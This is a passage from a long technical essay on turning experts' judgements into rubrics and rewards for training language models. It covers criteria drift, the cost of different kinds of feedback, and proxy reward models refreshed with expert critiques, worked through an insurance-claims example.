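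Li and colleagues realigned the graders without asking any expert to write a criterion. They assumed that a good published section should score higher than a model's attempt, and revised the instructions for writing rubrics until it did. In each round, they gave a language model the current instructions, the average gap between human and model scores, and the cases where the model's attempt scored higher, and it proposed new instructions. After seven rounds on sections from eight papers, they tested the revised instructions on five other papers. The gap moved from 4.2 points in the model's favour to as much as 2.8 points in favour of the published sections. The new rubrics rewarded leaving things out and keeping to the purpose of the section.

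The risk is that a process that must produce reasons to prefer the human text will produce some, even bad ones. The researchers told the model to avoid superficial giveaways, and they also checked that the gap was largest for well-written papers. Against GPT-5.6, it was 1.39 points for well-written papers and 0.37 for poorly written ones, as one would expect if the rubrics measured quality.

They then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new rubrics. On papers, its score rose from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where the published section gets 10. That was higher than every leading model they tested. Its score for story writing rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers think the judge used in training may have been too weak. After the first round of training on papers, the model did very well on the rubrics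 it had trained on, but fell from 10.4 to 7.0 on the next set. A second round of training fixed this.

All these scores come from LLM judges applying rubrics that the same team developed. The human evidence consists of 38 comparisons, in which the researchers preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's for 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and 19 of 20 story continuations. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since a coin would give 16 or more heads in 18 tosses less than once in a thousand tries. But the judges had designed the method, and they compared the trained model's writing only with the untrained model's, never with the published text or a stronger model's. These comparisons don't support the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", quoted in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026).

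### Checking a sample

Supporters of automation can accept nearly all of this. Meta's graders were wrong, but they were corrected with a handful of papers that experts had already written. On this view, experts should supply good examples and check a sample of what the models produce, rather than write each item.

The arithmetic supports this view, at least for common faults. If a share q of the rubrics is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. If 5% are faulty, a handler who reads 60 has a 95% chance of encountering at least one faulty rubric. If 300 randomly chosen rubrics are all sound, the handler can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the whole collection is faulty. Reading 300 at five minutes each takes 25 hours, whether the collection contains 2,000 rubrics or 200,000.

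Model-written rubrics also suit this kind of check because their faults tend to repeat. Meta generated all its rubrics from the same instructions, and changing those instructions changed every rubric. Experts writing by hand would each make different kinds of mistakes, and someone would have to find each one.

Sampling is less reliable at catching rare faults. Even if a sample of 300 rubrics contains no faults, 1 per cent of a full set of 20,000 could still be faulty. That is 200 rubrics, and a few of them might reward a dangerous dose. An insurer could send the handler every claim above a certain value, a random sample of the rest, and any claim for which rubrics from two different models rank the letters differently.

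Reading a rubric doesn't reveal what is missing from it, either. The bicarbonate rubric looks thorough, and its gap shows only when someone scores an answer that recommends the full 780 mEq. It would be better to check, as OpenAI advises, that each sampled rubric ranks a few letters in the same order as the handler does. This takes longer than five minutes, but it tests the scores the policy will learn from.

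We can still only guess how much such checks would improve a trained model. Gunjal and colleagues used the models' rubrics unchanged, and Meta's researchers judged the finished writing instead of the criteria. A fair test would train one copy of a model on rubrics written by experts, a second on rubrics written by a model alone, and a third on rubrics written by a model whose instructions an expert had corrected after checking a sample. Experts who had written none of the rubrics would then compare the results.

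## Can experts put their standards into written criteria?

Experts have to know their own standards to write a rubric or correct one that a model drafted, but people often work out their standards only while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners run into this problem and named it criteria drift.

### Criteria that change during grading

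The practitioners were checking how well a language model picked out names, such as those of people and companies, from 100 tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria for them to edit. It then wrote several possible checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions to an LLM judge. Meanwhile, they marked sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched those marks.

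The users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to start grading to work out what those criteria were. One said, "it's hard to know until you see it." Another thought the tool should make everyone read at least 20 examples first.

They changed their standards by adding criteria when they came across a new kind of mistake and by reinterpreting criteria they already had. For example, two people at first rejected any answer that included a word that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted answers if most of the words were proper nouns.

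Adding a criterion for a new mistake is clearly useful in reinforcement learning, but it is harder to judge whether a criterion should be relaxed. The rule may have been too strict, or the expert may have got used to poor work, in which case the model will be rewarded for what it already did before training. A claims handler who has just read 50 letters that promise payment too early may start to accept that mistake. Mixing in a few of a colleague's best letters would probably help.

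Some problems came from how EvalGen turned criteria into code, not from drift. Two users had a criterion against hashtags, but one didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same program, which looked for the # sign. The nine users rated how well the final checks matched their grades, and on a scale of 1 to 7 their ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. All of them were programmers, and the study didn't measure whether their later criteria were better than their first ones.

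Later work suggests that more grading doesn't always make evaluators' standards clearer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who assessed a chatbot's answers over three rounds merged several criteria into a few overall impressions and tended to favour answers with more references, whether or not the references were good. Comparing answers directly seems to work better. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), comparing pairs of outputs during training produced criteria that the human-written rubrics lacked, such as one against listing too much, though a language model made the comparisons.

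### From 100 graded queries to a reward

The Vanguard study of search queries is the most complete example of experts' grades becoming a training reward. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to reword a user's question as a search query. A fixed search system then fetched passages, and another model answered the question from them. The researchers built the reward in four steps:

1. They picked 100 questions with rewordings, making sure that some rewordings found the answer and some missed it. For each one, an expert looked at the retrieved passages and gave a grade of 0, 1 or 2 for whether they answered the question. The expert explained the grade by also scoring four aspects of the query from 0 to 2.
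2. They made those four aspects into a rubric for an LLM judge, with a description of what earns 0, 1 or 2 on each.
3. They checked that the judge's scores separated good queries from weak ones and put them in the experts' order.
4. They trained the model.

The rubric score is a weighted sum, where each s is the judge's mark out of 2:

R_expert = 0.35 × s_intent/2 + 0.25 × s_names/2 + 0.25 × s_specific/2 + 0.15 × s_clean/2

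The criteria are whether the query keeps what the user wanted to know, keeps the important names and dates, is specific enough to find the answer, and is a clean line of text. The full reward mixes this score with an automatic one:

R = a × R_search + (1 − a) × R_expert

R_search is higher when passages containing the known answer appear near the top of the results. It falls if the query drops important words from the question or is badly formed. The researchers tried setting a to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so the experts' rubric counted for 15%, 30% and 45% of the reward.

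Suppose a user asks how tall Blackpool Tower is. The table shows scores for three invented queries, with a = 0.85. The first query returns the answer in the second passage, and the other two don't return it.

| Query | Search score | Rubric score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackpool Tower height metres | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Blackpool Tower history | 0 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| tall towers | 0 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

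The automatic score can't tell the two failures apart, but the rubric can.

The researchers tested the trained models on about 9,000 new questions:

| Method | Groups with differing scores | Answer in the top three passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, not reworded | – | 71.9% |
| Rewording by a prompted model, no training | – | 67.9% |
| Training with a pass/fail reward | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Training with the search score only | 41.4% | 71.9% |
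| Training with the search score and 15% rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 6%" in Recall@3 (the last column) is the six-point difference between the last row and the model trained on pass/fail rewards, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged. Compared with the original question, the gain is 2.1 points, or about 190 more questions out of 9,000.

### Did the experts' criteria make the difference?

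The last two rows separate the rubric's effect from that of the automatic score fairly well. Adding the rubric raised the result by 2 points, and all three weightings gave nearly the same figure, although the researchers trained only one model for each. The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the details of the search score. When the researchers trained for the top ten passages and tested on the top three, the model without the rubric lost 3 points compared with one trained for the top three, while the models with the rubric lost at most 0.4.

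The comparison with the pass/fail reward is less reliable because only the graded rewards used resampling, in which the software drew new samples when every query in a group got the same score. Bansal and colleagues left resampling off for pass/fail so that the wasted groups would be visible, so some of the six points may come from resampling.

A bigger gap is that the study has no comparison with a rubric written by a model or a non-expert. Anyone who has used a search engine might suggest keeping the meaning and the names, being specific and writing a tidy query. The paper calls the printed criteria "domain-general" and says that a specialist field would replace them with its own. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers, not from Vanguard's customers. In the medical experiment, model-written rubrics did about as well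 as physicians' rubrics, so we can't assume that experts were necessary here.

The check before training was also weaker than it sounds, because the same 100 graded queries supplied sample answers for the judge's instructions, and the researchers don't report how often the judge agreed with the experts. Checking a rubric against experts' grades before training still seems like a good idea, and it takes little effort. But this study can't show how much specialist knowledge a rubric conveys.

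### Feedback on the rubric itself

At Vanguard, the researchers wrote the rubric and the experts filled in grades. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people who assess writing create the rubric themselves. The user fills in a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each level of quality. GPT-4.1 then scores the table against a "rubric of rubrics", checking whether the criteria fit the task, the levels are clearly different and the wording is descriptive. The user can click on a score to see the reason for it, or on a higher level to see why the rubric didn't reach it, and can ask for a rewritten rubric that would reach that level.

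Bai and colleagues had 36 people, nearly all of them students, write rubrics for advertisements and student speeches. The finished rubrics averaged 86 out of 100 for people using iRULER, 80 for people who saw scores without explanations, and 78 for people who got only an overall score and a general comment. However, GPT-4.1 both gave the advice and marked the rubrics, so some of the gain may come from people learning what GPT-4.1 scores highly. Two English tutors checked its marking of essays but not of rubrics. The study also didn't test whether a rubric ranked real advertisements as its author would, which a reward has to do.

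In a smaller but more relevant study, six people wrote a rubric, used it on a text and then revised it. One participant said that grading with a rubric immediately after writing it "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away". Another noticed that the score for organisation also reflected grammar, and narrowed the criterion. But the work was tiring. The first participant also said that judging the rubric and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two".

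EvalGen's programmers and these students are not much like a claims handler. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a tool for steering LLM scoring. The early study for Attune deliberately recruited people who already knew how to use LLM judges. There is still little evidence about how such tools work for experienced professionals who don't know how to use LLM judges.

### Writing down what everyone in the field knows

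Experts often leave things out of a criterion because their colleagues wouldn't need to be told. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write 103 questions with rubrics. To prevent these omissions, their rules required each criterion to contain everything the judge needed. For example, a criterion should read "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital of Canada".

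One of the Iraqi questions asks what people call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. The criterion "uses the right slang" would be enough for another Iraqi. The actual criteria state that the names mean "red" and "green", after the colours of the notes. Similarly, "applies the right clause" could become "applies the clause on burst pipes, because the plumber's report describes a sudden break". The new version is much easier to check but fits only one claim, so somebody has to rewrite it for each new claim.

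The other rules are that a criterion should test one thing, no mistake should lose points twice, and an answer that meets every criterion should be good. Experts can check the last rule by trying to write a bad letter that scores full marks.

Abdoli and colleagues also had a sensible way to handle drift. The experts wrote the positive criteria from their own reference answer before seeing the responses they would grade, and kept those criteria fixed. They added negative criteria only after reading each response. This keeps the idea of a good answer from shifting towards whatever the model produces, while still letting experts penalize mistakes that nobody predicted. An expert can't add criteria for every rollout in training, so the handler would have to turn common mistakes into permanent criteria.

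Some knowledge was hard to put into written criteria. The banknote rubric still includes "uses authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing", which helps only people who already know what sounds natural. All five AI judges came closer to the experts' scores on questions about language than on questions about culture, where criteria more often relied on a native speaker's sense of what is right. Other judges seem to have similar trouble. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an audit of 600 decisions in which most disagreements between the human check and GPT-4o were about completeness, specificity and clarity.

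### "This memo feels careless"

A finance manager who calls a memo careless is making a judgement of this kind. Suppose the owners of a family company receive a $40 million offer for it. They have 48 hours to accept, and if they do, they must promise not to talk to other buyers for 60 days. These terms come from *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a set of 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is wrong. The rest of the example is invented.

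Memo A values the company at $38 million and recommends accepting. The manager thinks it is careless but can't immediately say why. Memo B, which the manager likes, recommends asking for more time. Comparing the two, the manager notices that memo A gives sales growth as 12% in the summary and 9% in the table. It also refers to "similar deals" without naming any. Most importantly, it ignores the deadline. Memo B explains that a buyer in such a hurry may suspect the company is worth more.

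Each difference can become a yes-or-no criterion, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls "atomic". The manager then tries the criteria on a third memo.

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the summary match those in the tables | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Names the deals it uses for comparison | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
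| Explains that the terms would keep the owners from finding out what other buyers would pay | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **0** | **10** | **10** |

Memo C gets full marks, but the manager thinks it is careless too. It lists the deadline ninth among 14 risks and then recommends accepting anyway. The manager could add the criterion "the recommendation takes the deadline into account", but a judge would have to decide what that means. "Recommends asking for more time" is easier to check, but that criterion would penalise a good memo that recommends accepting because the owners urgently need the money.

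Even criteria that work can also lose part of the expert's judgement. When the manager sees that two growth figures don't match, they start to doubt every other number in the memo, including those they can't check. The rubric deducts three points for the mismatch but doesn't change how the other numbers are scored. "Careless" was partly a judgement about how far to rely on the writer, which a list of separate criteria doesn't capture. The manager also forgave a typing error in memo B that a model drafting the rubric might well have penalised.

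Maloo gives zero to any answer that adopts the predicted wrong reading, because such answers still met about half of the other criteria. This is reasonable for a test, but in training it could give every memo in a group zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Giving those memos a quarter of the points they earned on the other criteria would keep them at the bottom while still ranking them against each other.

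### When two experts disagree

A second manager might disagree and think the typing error matters. The physicians' grades for HealthBench don't support the common suspicion that such disagreements come from a few unusually harsh or lenient people. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion explained about 16%. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

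The remaining 82% depended on the particular case or on how a physician happened to judge it that day, and the data can't separate the two. A tool could separate them by occasionally showing experts a case they had already graded. If the manager gives memo C a different grade a week later, it is probably too early to debate that grade with a colleague.

It is also hard to predict which cases will divide experts. A predictor based on features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A more practical way to find disagreements is to have a second expert grade some of the same cases.

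Groups of experts can still differ systematically. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, so they couldn't tell how much of the models' better performance on Egyptian questions was real. In training, leniency does little harm if one person's standard applies to every attempt at the same task, but it matters if a lenient expert grades four of the eight letters about the same claim and a strict expert grades the other four.

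If two claims handlers give a letter 1 and 0, an average reward of 0.5 represents neither view and hides why they disagree. Software should show both verdicts and the reasons for them. Sometimes one handler will have noticed that the task is missing a fact, which they can add, or the two will have read a criterion differently and can reword it. If their standards do differ, the insurer has to choose one.

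### What software for writing criteria should do

The software should first show experts a pair of real outputs, because people seem to see differences more reliably than they apply scales. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys assess answers to 30 legal tasks, which a model had written at three levels of quality. When the attorneys chose between two answers, the resulting order had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. When they scored answers with a rubric, the correlation was only 0.15. The test may have put rubrics at a disadvantage. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, points out that the better answers were better in every respect, whereas rubrics are most useful when answers have different strengths. Yang, Chen and colleagues also hadn't checked the rubrics against graded answers. Choosing between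 two answers still doesn't show why an expert prefers one, so the software should ask for the reason and offer to turn it into a criterion.

The scores on those outputs should update as soon as the expert edits a criterion, so that the expert can tell whether the edit did anything. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA, two families of open models. A claims handler could rewrite a criterion completely and get the same scores. EvalGen's users particularly liked a table that showed every check on all 100 outputs, including those they hadn't graded.

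Each version of the rubric should stay on file, along with the outputs that prompted the change. When the handler relaxes a rule, the software can then show which old letters have changed rank, for the handler to approve or reject. iRULER, by contrast, replaces the whole table without marking the changes when a user accepts its suggested rubric. Bai and colleagues chose this design to keep the screen simple. This is reasonable for an essay but risky for a reward, where even a small change in points can matter.

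Finally, the rubric should be tested on judgements that weren't used to write it. Agreement among AI judges can't replace this test. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria on which five AI judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with the expert raters. On medical conversations and everyday chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. *PReMISE* (2026) uses a better method, drawing a rubric from 1,000 human choices and testing it on 3,000 others.

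A claims handler can't supply 3,000 choices, but 50 would give a rough estimate of how often the rubric agrees with the handler. If the rubric picks the handler's preferred letter in 40 of 50 new pairs, the true agreement rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Whether that is good enough depends on how often a second handler would agree with the first, which is another reason to collect some grades twice. It is worth using the ten misses to fix the rubric, but the handler will then need new pairs to test the revised version.

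## Which kind of feedback makes best use of an expert's time?

The claims handler spends hours writing a rubric, testing it on 50 pairs of letters and finding 50 more pairs after each revision. Choosing between letters is only one way to use that time. The table shows six kinds of feedback the handler could give on a reply to the claim for the ruined kitchen floor.

| Feedback | Example | What training can learn from it | What it costs the expert |
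|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "6 out of 10" | How good the letter is, but not why | Reading one letter and keeping a steady scale in mind |
| Choice | "B is better than A" | Which letter ranks higher, but not by how much | Reading two letters |
| Correction | Changing "we will pay" to "we will send an adjuster" | Where the fault is and what should replace it | Reading one letter and editing it |
| Demonstration | A complete reply | One good answer, but nothing about how bad answers rank | Writing a whole letter |
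| Comment on one step | "Open the contract before booking the inspection" | Which part of the attempt went wrong | Following the attempt closely enough to find the step |
| Written critique | A paragraph on the letter's strengths and faults | Reasons that may apply to other letters too | Reading one letter and several minutes of writing |

Experts who give feedback on long documents spend most of their time reading. At 200 words a minute, a 1,000-word report takes five minutes to read. Scoring it takes a few more seconds, and writing a sentence to explain the score takes perhaps 30, so the explanation adds only about a tenth to the time. Choosing between two such reports takes ten minutes, even without an explanation, because the expert has to read both. A 200-word letter takes only a minute to read, so the same explanation adds about half to the time and has to be more useful to be worth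 writing.

Choosing between two letters provides at most one bit of information, scoring a letter from 0 to 10 at most about 3.5 bits, and ranking eight letters at most about 15. People rarely reach these limits. The attorneys in the legal test, for example, ordered answers much more accurately by choosing between them than by scoring them with a rubric.

### Several kinds of feedback in one format

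An expert can give more than one kind of feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, an interface that collects several kinds and converts them into a common format. They designed it for simulated agents, such as a character moving through a small grid. The user can rate an attempt with a slider, drag attempts into order, suggest a better action at a particular step, demonstrate the task, or mark the important part of the picture with a brush.

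Each piece of feedback becomes a record of what it refers to (a whole attempt, a segment or a single step), what the user gave (such as a score, an action or an annotation), and who gave it and when. This makes it easy to convert some kinds of feedback into others. A correction can become a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original, and a demonstration can become an attempt with the highest possible reward. A handler who edits one sentence of a letter also supplies a comparison, without reading a second letter.

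Combining the records requires some idea of how reliable each kind is. Metz and colleagues use a standard model of imperfect choice. For two letters with true rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that the expert picks A is:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here β measures how consistently the expert picks the better option. If two letters have rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, an expert with β = 1 picks the better one 65% of the time, and an expert with β = 5 picks it 95% of the time. Metz and colleagues suggest that β may vary with the kind of feedback, the task, the stage of training, and the expert's knowledge and tiredness. They propose estimating it partly by asking people about the same attempts more than once. They had not yet run a large user study, so their prototype shows how to combine kinds of feedback but not which kind is best.

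### What user studies have found since

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) compared some of these kinds of feedback in a study of 26 people, who taught an agent to cross a grid along a path that only they could see. In each of four rounds, participants either chose the better of two routes, wrote a comment whose overall tone became the reward, or wrote a critique that a language model turned into labels for particular squares. The researchers also simulated perfectly accurate feedback.

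| Feedback over four rounds | Runs in which the agent then followed the path exactly |
|---|---|
| Computer: accurate score for the whole route | 0% |
| Computer: accurate mark for every step | 25% |
| People: choice between two routes | 0% |
| People: overall tone of a comment | 0% |
| People: critique, without guidance on how to write it | 0% |
| People: critique, with guidance | 25.5% |

The agent's error fell by 42% after one guided critique, more than after a round of accurate marks for every step. Critiques could also mention squares the agent hadn't visited, which a score for its route can't do. Even a perfectly accurate score helped little when the agent couldn't determine which steps had contributed to it.

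Without guidance, people wrote things like "follow the gray path", which meant nothing to a model that couldn't see the path. The guidance, only two paragraphs long, told people to refer to numbered steps or landmarks and to avoid comparisons with earlier attempts. About 71% of the resulting labels were correct, so the language model still misread much of the feedback. The participants also knew the right answer exactly, which an expert judging a letter often doesn't. The study compared rounds of feedback rather than minutes of work.

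Adding typed instructions to demonstrations saved no time in one study that measured it. In *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, Zhu (2026) had 34 people teach a simulated racing car by driving it. Half could also type instructions such as "slow down at turns", which a language model turned into the structure of the driving program. The program learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning.

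Both groups' cars reached similar speeds on the practice track, but people who could give instructions used 44% less demonstration data, and their cars did better on new tracks. The people who could give instructions took an average of 36 minutes, compared with 28 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. The data figures probably count time steps, in which case the instructions saved less than three minutes of driving. Driving a toy car is quick to demonstrate, but a claims handler has to write whole letters as demonstrations, so a few sentences of instruction might save much more time.

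### From a comment to reward code

A language model can also turn comments into a program that calculates the reward. In *Text2Reward* (2023), users commented on a video of a robot, and a language model revised the reward code. These revisions helped the robot towards a fixed goal, whereas *ROSETTA* let people change the goal as they went along, with comments as short as "Actually red".

The system first uses GPT-4o to rewrite the person's new comment so that it makes sense by itself, drawing on the robot's last attempt and the earlier comments. For example, "no, get it to the center" becomes an instruction to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back, as the person had asked before. GPT-4o then divides the goal into stages, each with its own reward. Finally, another model writes several versions of the reward code, and the system trains a robot on each.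 The person watches the results and picks one.

People were more satisfied with the robot's new behaviour after 86% of 116 comments. Picking the best of several videos probably helped. The robots also met the code's definition of success in 87% of attempts on average. However, when the system mostly ignored an oddly worded comment and barely changed the code, the robot could succeed at the old goal without doing anything the person had asked for.

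One person asked the robot to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of carrying it there. They chose a robot that pushed the ball feebly and had a success rate of zero over robots that carried it to the right place. The push mattered more to them than the position, but their comment hadn't made this clear.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three requirements for reward code: it must compile, run and match what the person meant. Software can check the first two. A claims handler who can't read Python can check the third by reading the rewritten comment and comparing letters from before and after the change.

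The code also needs access to the relevant facts. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that reward programs are fairly easy to read and modify, but they can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour if the available data leaves out something important. Code could easily apply the comment "don't close the claim before the inspection", because the claim's status is in the insurer's records. A comment like "this sounds cold" would need an LLM judge instead.

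### Why a judge needs reasons

A judge trained only on an expert's choices can learn to choose correctly for bad reasons, since even a guess between two answers is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' explanations with human-written critiques. Of the choices each model got right, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed explanation. In one example, a judge picked the better account of the French Revolution for its structure and called both accounts accurate, whereas the human had rejected the other account for its errors. Such a judge could easily prefer a well-structured account that was wrong.

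Wang and colleagues trained judges to match the main points of the human critiques as well as the choices, and this made their choices more accurate. Since critiques are expensive, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used them for only 12,000 of 60,000 pairs. One model learned from the critiques to list the points that a good explanation should cover, and then did the same for the 48,000 pairs that had only a choice. A second model compared the judge's explanation with the list and scored it:

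2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the judge got right, u the number it missed and e the number it got wrong. If a list has five points and the judge gets three right and misses two, it scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it misses one of those two and gets the other wrong, it scores 6/9, or 0.67, because a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. The resulting judges did better on seven tests than judges trained on choices alone.

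An expert therefore may not need to explain every choice. In robotics, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) similarly makes the reason for each choice optional. But 12,000 critiques would still take 1,000 hours at five minutes each.

### Train, stop and ask again

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert feedback a whole training run needs. They used a stronger language model in place of a human expert. It could write thousands of detailed critiques, so the results show what might be possible with an expert patient enough to do the same.

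| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word short story | Write a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in an AI alignment project |
| Gain when the expert scored every attempt | 39 points out of 100 | 18 points out of 100 |

The last row is the most that training could achieve in each setting, though it took on the order of 100,000 expert scores. To use fewer, Ye and Benton had a weaker model do most of the scoring as a proxy reward model. The proxy was based on the same model as the policy. Their procedure was a loop:

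1. Train the policy on the proxy's scores.
2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall, the sign of over-optimisation.
3. Have the expert write critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, and continue training.

They updated the proxy either by putting a rubric or sample critiques in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on the expert's critiques. For fine-tuning, they collected new critiques at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the scores to fall. The table shows how much of the possible gain each method achieved, and how many fewer expert samples (outputs the expert has graded) it needed than having the expert score everything.

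| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with only the expert's original grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Automatic prompt optimisation, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy with updated prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

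Fine-tuning the proxy clearly worked best. For research plans, updating the prompt worked no better than keeping the original grading instructions. Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge of its own plans, so a rubric may have added little. An insurer would do well to test an unaided judge before paying a handler to improve it.

An optimised prompt could not replace training in Ye and Benton's experiments, although they tried it with only hundreds to about a thousand expert samples.

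### What made the feedback useful

Ye and Benton measured how well a proxy matched the expert by comparing advantages, meaning each score's difference from the average, instead of raw scores. In the first example, the handler's rubric gave the four claim letters 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If a proxy gave them 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, both sets would average 0.5. Multiplying each letter's two advantages gives 0.15, −0.01, 0.03 and 0.03, which average 0.05. Dividing that by the two standard deviations, 0.3 and 0.22, gives a correlation of about 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Measuring this reliably over a whole set of tasks took about 1,000 expert samples.

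Written critiques made a large difference. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps of every update, even with as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. A proxy trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. This suggests that experts who find it hard to give scores may not need to. The comparison isn't quite fair to scores, though, because the score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first.

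Human critiques may also be less informative. Ye and Benton told the expert model to write its critique first and base its score on that critique, but people often reach a verdict first and then look for reasons, which may not be the ones that led to it. The surgeons who left out most of their decisions when teaching would probably write incomplete critiques too.

Which outputs the expert had seen also mattered. Ye and Benton took the story-writing proxies from successive updates and used each to train a new policy from scratch. The proxy that had learned only from the untrained policy's stories could not produce the full gain, but those that had also learned from later stories could. All the proxies judged early stories about equally well, so testing them on those stories wouldn't have revealed the difference.

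Ye and Benton found that choosing "informative" samples produced no better a proxy than random selection. They tried outputs on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most and outputs on which it disagreed most with the expert. They tested this only for prompts, which used five or ten critiques at a time, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning. Metz and colleagues cite an earlier robotics study with 27 people in which well-chosen questions did help.

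The experiment covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The differences between methods were large compared with the variation between runs, but a human expert could change the results in ways that more runs wouldn't reveal.

### The same work in human hours

A person grading the stories would need about five minutes to read 1,000 words, and might need another ten to write a useful critique. The table applies these times to the approximate number of stories each method needed.

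| Method | Share of possible gain | Stories | Hours, reading only | Hours, reading and critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scores everything | 100% | 150,000 | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, most data | 100% | 50,000 | 4,200 | 12,500 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, least data | 80% | 7,500 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Proxy with rubric in its prompt | 35% | 3,000 | 250 | 750 |

Even the cheapest fine-tuned proxy would take one person nearly a year of full-time work, or $750,000 at the $400 an hour that AI companies have paid civil rights attorneys. For research plans, the smaller of two successful fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 samples and added 1,500 at each update. At 15 minutes per sample, the first batch alone would take 750 hours, and judging an experiment properly surely takes longer than 15 minutes.

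The expert would also hold up the training. An update with 1,500 stories would take one person 375 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. Ten experts could do it in a week, but they would have to agree on what makes a good story.

The rubric method used 3,000 samples but needed far fewer written critiques. Each rubric for stories drew on only ten. Ye and Benton used 800 graded stories to choose among candidate rubrics, and another 100 each time they checked for over-optimisation. A human could do this checking by giving scores alone, so the method would probably take closer to 250 hours than 750, with nearly all of that time spent testing the rubric rather than writing it.

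### What a feedback interface needs

An interface for experts should therefore ask for a short written reason with each judgement and let the expert attach it to a specific sentence or step. It should briefly explain what the software can and can't interpret, since two paragraphs of guidance made such a difference on the grid. It should also show the expert how the software has interpreted each comment. Zhu's program displayed a summary of its driving strategy, and one participant, who didn't know how to program, noticed that it used the word "border" for sharp corners. The participant then used the same word to define a straight road precisely.

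The letters should come from the current policy, with new ones after each stretch of training. The interface should also reserve part of the expert's time for checking, even when the schedule is tight. If letters' scores typically vary by 10 points, the average of 100 letters has a standard error of 1 point, while the average of 20 has one of 2.2. A check of 20 letters is therefore enough to notice a collapse, but could miss a slow decline of two or three points. It would probably be more efficient to have the handler compare old and new replies to the same claim, without knowing which is which, because differences between claims would not affect the result.

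Suppose the handler has one 40-hour week. Reading a 200-word letter takes a minute, and writing a critique takes three more. The handler could write 300 critiques in half the week, and give 1,200 scores, or do 12 checks of 100 letters each, in the other half. But 300 critiques is a tenth of the smallest first batch that Ye and Benton used for fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on too few samples made it a worse judge. With only a week, the handler should probably use the critiques to improve a rubric, and fine-tune a proxy only if colleagues can supply thousands more critiques.

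## Can experts who do not program build training environments?

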